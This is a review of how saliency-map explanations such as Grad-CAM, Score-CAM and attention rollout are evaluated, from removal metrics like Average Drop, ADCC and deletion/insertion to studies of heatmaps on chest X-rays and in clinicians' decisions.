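Average Drop comes from the Grad-CAM++ paper and needs only one masked image per map. It multiplies the image by the heatmap, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that only the bright regions stay fully visible. If the class has probability $y_c$ on the full image and $o_c$ on the masked one, the drop for that image is

$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; y_c - o_c)}{y_c}$$

and the score is the average over many images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%, and a rise counts as zero. Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images on which the probability rises.

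Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed how easily an uninformative map can score well on these measures. Their Fake-CAM has the value 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0. The map explains nothing, but the masked image is almost identical to the original. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in percent. The last column, ADCC, is the measure they propose as a replacement.

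| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) | ADCC (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 75.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.8 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 75.9 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 13.3 | 54.2 | 78.1 |

Fake-CAM beat every real method on the first two measures. Changing one corner pixel moves the probability slightly up or down, and Increase in Confidence counts every rise, however small. Fake-CAM fails the deletion and insertion tests because its map has the same value almost everywhere, so it gives no useful order for removing or restoring pixels.

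The same weakness affects comparisons between real methods. Grad-CAM++'s maps averaged 44% of the maximum value and Grad-CAM's averaged 22%, so Grad-CAM++ left much more of the picture visible to the network. Average Drop alone can't show whether Grad-CAM++ found better regions or only larger ones.

ADCC combines Average Drop with complexity and coherency. Complexity is the average value of the map. Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method runs again on the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus Average Drop, so it is close to zero if any of the three is. Fake-CAM scores close to zero because its complexity is 100%.

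Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) showed in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that an uninformative map can also get a good ADCC score. Their HalfCAM is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Masking an image with it halves almost every pixel value, which probably leaves most objects recognisable, and its complexity of 50% is not far above the 42% of Score-CAM's maps. On 1,000 ImageNet images, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods, while its ROAD score was correctly low.

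They also checked the measures against known answers, using images of coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds. All classes had the same kinds of background, so only the shape identified the class. Average Drop agreed least with the right answers, both there and on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds where maps are scored by removing body parts. The best measure on the shapes was ARCC, their version of ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop, but the shapes were often very small, which favours any measure that penalises large maps. On FunnyBirds, ARCC did no better than ROAD alone.

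### Methods that resemble the test

Score-CAM's good result on Average Drop is partly circular, because Score-CAM chooses its weights by scoring masked images and the test uses almost the same procedure, scoring the image masked with the finished heatmap.

This means the result does not independently confirm Score-CAM's maps, though they may still be correct. In the test with the blind band, Score-CAM highlighted a region that could not affect the output. Its lead over Grad-CAM was also much smaller on ADCC, where it was three points ahead on ResNet-50 and two points behind on ResNeXt-101.

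RISE, the saliency method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the deletion and insertion tests, has a similar advantage. It covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the class probability under each, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities.

### How much the protocol matters in breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how the choice of protocol affects the ranking of methods. Their data were 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared seven saliency methods on a vision transformer they had trained, which classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

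They varied the filling, how much of the curve they counted, and whether the map depended on the class. Three of the fillings replaced patches with a fixed value that was far darker than any scan, far brighter than any scan, or equal to the scan's own minimum. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the chosen patches from the attention calculation, so they need no replacement value. Convolutional networks have no direct equivalent, because their filters need a value in every cell.

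The table shows deletion scores for four of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout is a class-specific version of attention rollout that uses gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Scan minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
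| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods with every filling, never more than 0.01 apart. These figures support a weaker claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the filling. The filling mainly changed how well the test separated good maps from random order. Grad-CAM was only 0.008 better than random with black patches, but 0.176 better with attention masking. When only the first 30% of removals were counted, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM (lower is better).

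The largest change came from removing the information about the class. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so for a fair comparison the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and its rank fell from joint first to last of eight maps, though it still did better than random order. Much of its lead therefore came from information about the class, which an explanation of a class score ought to use. This is a reason not to rank class-specific maps against general attention maps, but it isn't a reason to avoid Grad-CAM.

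HiResCAM's poor result is consistent with its proof, which covers only networks with a single linear layer after the explained features. All these results come from one network with modest accuracy, evaluated on a small test set.

### An audit across architectures

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran deletion and insertion tests on four networks that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They used attention rollout to explain ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer. They used Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid, and for two convolutional networks, a ResNet18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet121.

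When removed pixels were set to zero, ViT-Tiny with rollout had a deletion score of 0.211. With Grad-CAM, the scores were 0.432 for Swin-Tiny, 0.495 for the ResNet and 0.525 for the DenseNet. These are averages over three training runs and 594 test images per network. Because both the network and the explanation method changed, we can't conclude from the gap that plain transformers are easier to explain or that rollout is better than Grad-CAM.

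Jia and colleagues propose that a method is more faithful when it directly uses the network's own mechanism, as rollout uses attention weights. Resolution may matter just as much. On these 64-pixel images, ViT-Tiny's map had 256 cells, while Swin-Tiny's last grid was only 2 by 2, so its Grad-CAM map ranked 4,096 pixels from four values.

As a control, they applied RISE to all four networks, and the deletion scores fell to between 0.091 and 0.130. They conclude that the gap came from the explanation methods, not from what the networks had learned. This is plausible, but RISE sets hidden pixels to zero, exactly as the deletion test did, so its low scores are partly circular too.

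They then repeated the deletion test with blurred filling. They also ran the audit on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of sound and defective industrial products, training each network once. The table shows deletion scores, and the wafer figures also come from single runs.

| Network and method | Wafers, zero filling | Wafers, blurred filling | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
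| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

With blurring, the two transformers fell from the best two places to the worst two. Jia and colleagues suggest that a blurred defect remains partly visible, which penalises a map that pinpoints it. On the product photographs, ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score, although its maps overlapped the hand-drawn defects best, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on these photographs for all three networks tested with Grad-CAM. Deletion scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network, filling and dataset used.

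### Two examples of current practice

Two applied papers from 2026 use these tests on small convolutional networks. Both use 200 test images and blurred filling, and compare Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with a random order.

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a network to recognise 38 hand signs. Deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.081 for Grad-CAM, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.211 for random order. Insertion scores, where higher is better, were 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for random order. These results support the claim that the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highly matter more to the prediction, on average, than random pixels.

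Beating random order doesn't show that each map is specific to its image. A fixed blob in the centre might also beat random order if the hand is usually near the middle of the picture, and the paper did not test one. The highlighted region also doesn't contain all the evidence, because masking the image with the Grad-CAM map lowered the network's confidence by 53.7% on average.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, tested a classifier of diseases in radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. On insertion, the two kinds of map scored 0.932 and 0.925, compared with 0.902 for random order. On deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for random order. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. They consider insertion and Average Drop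 more informative for such images.

The explanation is plausible, and it also casts doubt on the random control. Blurring scattered pixels damages texture across the whole leaf, while blurring one compact region leaves most of it intact. Restoring scattered pixels brings back some texture everywhere, which may be why random order scored 0.902 on insertion. Removing random blocks the size of a map cell would be a fairer comparison.

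The insertion gap of 0.02 to 0.03 supports only the claim that the highlighted regions restore the prediction slightly sooner than random pixels do. The paper's abstract also claims that Grad-CAM indicates that the network relies on diseased parts of the leaf. The removal tests cannot establish this, because they included no comparison of the maps with outlines of the diseased areas.

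## Studies with people and medical images

Removal tests, including those on breast MRI, measure how a network responds to altered images, not whether people who see the heatmap understand the network better or make better decisions. Researchers have studied these effects on paid online workers and, more recently, on doctors and radiographers. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where class activation maps became common on chest X-rays and a misleading map could harm a patient.

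### What online workers could tell from the maps

The Grad-CAM paper includes two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs from Pascal VOC 2007 that contained exactly two labelled categories. They made a map for each category and asked 43 workers which of the two categories each map showed. Each method produced 90 maps, and nine workers rated each one.

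Workers chose the right category for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying the Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation map. With guided backpropagation alone they were right 44.44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. For deconvolution, a similar pixel-level method, multiplying by the heatmap raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%. The heatmap therefore adds information about the class, but workers still misjudged almost four maps in ten.

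The other study tested whether a map helps people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09% on Pascal VOC and AlexNet had 69.20%. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not use the predictions to tell which network was better. They showed 54 workers one map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 means "slightly more reliable" and 2 means "clearly more reliable". VGG-16's average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

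Most of the workers' preference for the better network was already there when they saw guided backpropagation maps without Grad-CAM. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, those maps barely changed when a network's weights were randomised, so the workers may just have preferred the cleaner picture. The study compared only one pair of networks, and neither study tested the plain heatmap that most software draws.

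Both studies measure how people judge a map, not whether the map is faithful to the network. The crowd workers found Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the object than HiResCAM's, although HiResCAM's describe the network more accurately. To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for class activation maps and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, all of which are weak. On 1,374 questions about pictures, Grad-CAM's correlation with records of where people looked to find the answer was only 0.136.

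In another experiment in the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still covered the right animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a rescaled heatmap can look equally convincing whether the network considers a class certain or practically impossible.

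### Doctors and nurses

The same paper contains an early example of using heatmaps to find a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

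The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. In the example maps, it now highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

This is better evidence than the workers' ratings because it doesn't depend on the maps looking right. The heatmaps suggested a cause, the researchers changed the data accordingly, and accuracy rose. But the example doesn't show that the heatmaps were necessary, because sorting the errors by gender or counting the men and women in the training pictures would have pointed to the same fault.

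### Class activation maps on chest X-rays

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with disease labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The network ends in GAP and one linear layer, so its heatmaps are true class activation maps. It outputs a separate yes-or-no probability instead of a softmax over classes, so its maps avoid the ambiguity that arises with softmax, where adding the same values to every class's map leaves the predictions unchanged.

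Four radiologists labelled 420 test X-rays. The researchers scored each radiologist and the network, CheXNet, against the labels of the other four readers. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, CheXNet reached 0.435, the radiologists averaged 0.387, and the best radiologist reached 0.442. These low scores reflect how much radiologists disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray, which makes it hard to say where a correct heatmap should be bright.

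The CheXNet paper shows only selected maps, captioned by a radiologist, and doesn't measure their accuracy. One map is for a patient with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) who already has a chest tube, the standard treatment. According to the caption, the model detects the abnormal lung. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, point out that chest tubes are frequent in this collection's pneumothorax X-rays, so a network might learn to detect the tube. The map's 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to separate a thin tube from the lung around it.

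### The metal marker

Zech and colleagues reproduced CheXNet to find out whether it would work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a network of Indiana hospitals and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had supplied the CheXNet data. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

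A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sites, but 0.815 on Indiana's. Ranking the X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set. Within each of these two hospitals, where knowing the site doesn't help, the trained model's AUC was only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other.

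Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Its heatmaps were brightest near the corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side.

The heatmaps with the metal marker therefore came from the hospital classifier, not from the pneumonia model. They show that the marker can reveal which hospital an image came from, but not that the pneumonia model used it. The evidence that pneumonia models use the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment without heatmaps. Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

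| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital an X-ray came from predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern holds in both directions.

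The hospital classifier's maps also need careful interpretation. Zech and colleagues applied softmax in each of the 49 cells and found that, on average, 35.7 cells each gave one hospital a probability of at least 95%. They concluded that most regions of an X-ray contain clues to which hospital it came from. But such a deep network has wide receptive fields, so a cell over the lung may carry information from the corner of the image. For their example heatmaps, they subtracted the maps of both other hospitals from the NIH map. The result isn't quite a contrast map, because a pattern shared by all three doesn't cancel when two are subtracted from one.

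Heatmaps also failed to show how a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones without error. The researchers discovered the reason only when they looked through the images by hand. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, which stored files with black and white reversed. A heatmap shows where evidence lies, so it doesn't help much in finding a difference that covers the whole image.

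### Measuring the maps against radiologists

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, treating each pixel as a yes-or-no prediction.

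The study used two baselines. The first was the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, a single map used for every patient. The second was a network trained to draw the outlines or boxes.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline or box, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
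| Best saliency method (XRAI, which scores whole regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average map. Grad-CAM did no better than the average map on pneumothorax and did worse on pneumonia. Someone who knows where pneumonia usually appears could therefore locate it about as well as most of these methods, without looking at the patient's X-ray.

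Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability by training the same network twice and comparing the maps with SSIM, the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. XRAI was the most repeatable, at 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. Grad-CAM exceeded the researchers' minimum of 0.5 on pneumonia but not on pneumothorax. Outlines from two networks trained to outline pneumothorax had an SSIM of 0.976, though such outlines leave most of the image blank, which raises the score.

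Low repeatability doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful. Two networks with the same accuracy may use different evidence, and then faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree. But the result matters for a clinic, because a routine update to the network could change the explanation for an X-ray without changing the diagnosis.

In the randomisation test, a method passed if randomisation changed its map as much as switching to a different patient would. Grad-CAM passed on both collections, as did guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which had both failed in Adebayo's tests. They may have passed because the threshold was lenient, since chest X-rays of different patients look similar. XRAI, the best method at locating disease, failed, and no method passed every test.

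A larger comparison, published in 2022, reached a similar conclusion. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the work, which Harvard Medical School describes in *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Rajpurkar had helped create CheXNet, which popularised this kind of heat map. The researchers compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley in *Solving the 'black box'*, and the researchers judged the maps not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

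Smaller studies of other scans found worse results. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. The maps highlighted the right slice in 37 cases and the core of the lesion in none. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for a muscle disease. They complained of broad highlights, wrong locations and a bias towards one side. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

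These comparisons all score a map by where doctors see disease, so, like localisation benchmarks, they would give a low score to a faithful map of a network that relies on a metal marker. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, avoided this problem by changing the X-rays slightly and checking whether the map changed with the output. For one commercial prototype, the altered images lowered the AUC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map. Experts who tried to pick out the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time. A doctor using that prototype would not have been able to tell from the heatmap or the X-ray that the output had become worse.

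### Whether heatmaps change decisions

How closely a map agrees with radiologists may not predict whether it helps them. Only studies that measure decisions can show whether maps help, and their results are mixed.

The best-known positive result is by Senoner and colleagues (2024). Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report that radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an AI that showed saliency maps than with the same kind of AI without them. The radiologists who saw the maps followed correct predictions more often and overruled wrong ones more often.

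In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM heatmaps to 99.9% with them, and reading time fell by about a quarter. But each radiologist read the scans first without the heatmaps and then with them. They may have remembered some scans, and a second look can correct mistakes even without help. A fairer design would give half the readers the heatmaps first.

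Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, deliberately used a weak model, a ResNet-152 that had done well on its original test data but was right on only 12 of 21 bone X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. Nine of the 21 showed an abnormality, so answering "normal" every time would have scored the same. The 94 participants, 54 of them students, each saw three examinations. They judged each examination first from the X-ray alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the model's diagnosis and its confidence.

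The feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong or when students looked at X-rays with an abnormality. A heatmap that helps only when the model is right doesn't help a reader decide when to trust it. Participants' stated trust in the AI fell during the study, but its mistakes still misled them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier work in which clinicians likewise said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

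The clearest negative result comes from a study, summarised in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw predictions and explanations from a deliberately biased AI, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. Because the fall reflects the predictions and explanations together, it shows that the explanations were not an adequate safeguard, but not that they made accuracy worse.

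Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. Of these, 88% thought it important that an AI explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a box around the finding with a written report above the other formats. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, but the survey doesn't show how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation.

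Arun and colleagues also cite a study from before 2020 in which clinicians did no better with a model's prediction and a saliency map than with the prediction alone. Who sees the explanation seems to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports one study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. In another, radiologists did better with explanations of features in the X-ray at hand than with comparisons to typical examples.

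In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), primary care doctors who used the tool in practice found its heatmap useful for locating a single abnormality, although the tool flagged too many X-rays. This is a modest use, and the doctor can check the marked spot by looking at the X-ray.

### The dispute over single diagnoses

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues published an influential argument against using after-the-fact explanations of a model's output for individual patients. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise it, these explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, and even a correct account of how the model reached its output doesn't show that the output is true. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models that people can understand directly, similarly objects that saliency maps show only which parts of an image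 a network uses.

The objection about approximation is weaker for class activation maps than for most explanations, because the maps are exact until software enlarges the grid. But the objection about justification would hold even for a perfect map. Suppose a network mistakes a tumour in the lower left lung for pneumonia. A faithful heatmap would highlight that area, where a doctor would expect to see pneumonia, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

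Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and people still rely on them. In one experiment they cite, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Their strongest evidence is the 4.7-point gain with lung lesions, which contradicts the claim that heatmaps never help. But the studies of the 457 clinicians and of the radiographers with the weak model show that the benefit can disappear when the model is wrong, which is when a safeguard is most needed.

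Some developers use heatmaps to flag individual predictions that may be wrong. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025), a study of rare breast tumours on ultrasound, reports that heatmaps from misclassified scans often missed the important features. It advises radiologists to doubt a prediction if its heatmap focuses beyond the tumour's edge. This is more defensible than treating a good heatmap as confirmation, because it only makes doctors more cautious, and a heatmap focused inside the tumour is still little evidence that the diagnosis is right.

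The case for heatmaps is stronger when developers use them to look for faults across many images. A single odd map may be an accident, but when a pattern appears across hundreds, developers can test the suspected cause by changing the data, as in the example of the doctors and nurses. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* (2022) averaged Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 chest X-rays and found that the model generally focused on the lungs rather than the borders. An average can hide a shortcut that appears in only a few images, or in a different place each time, so developers also need to look at individual maps.

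In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians rated 100 heatmaps from correctly classified chest X-rays and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. In nine of the heatmaps, they also noticed attention to artefacts, such as marks unrelated to disease. The average rating is weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful to the model, and the review left out the X-rays that the model got wrong. The nine heatmaps are more useful because they give the developers specific images to investigate.

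Even this use has limits. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adebayo and others in which explanations could fail to reveal that a model relied on a misleading cue, and Zech's team had to look at the X-rays themselves to find the reversed colours. Testing at an outside hospital would have exposed the pneumonia model's weakness without any heatmap, though the heatmaps from the hospital classifier helped suggest a reason for it.
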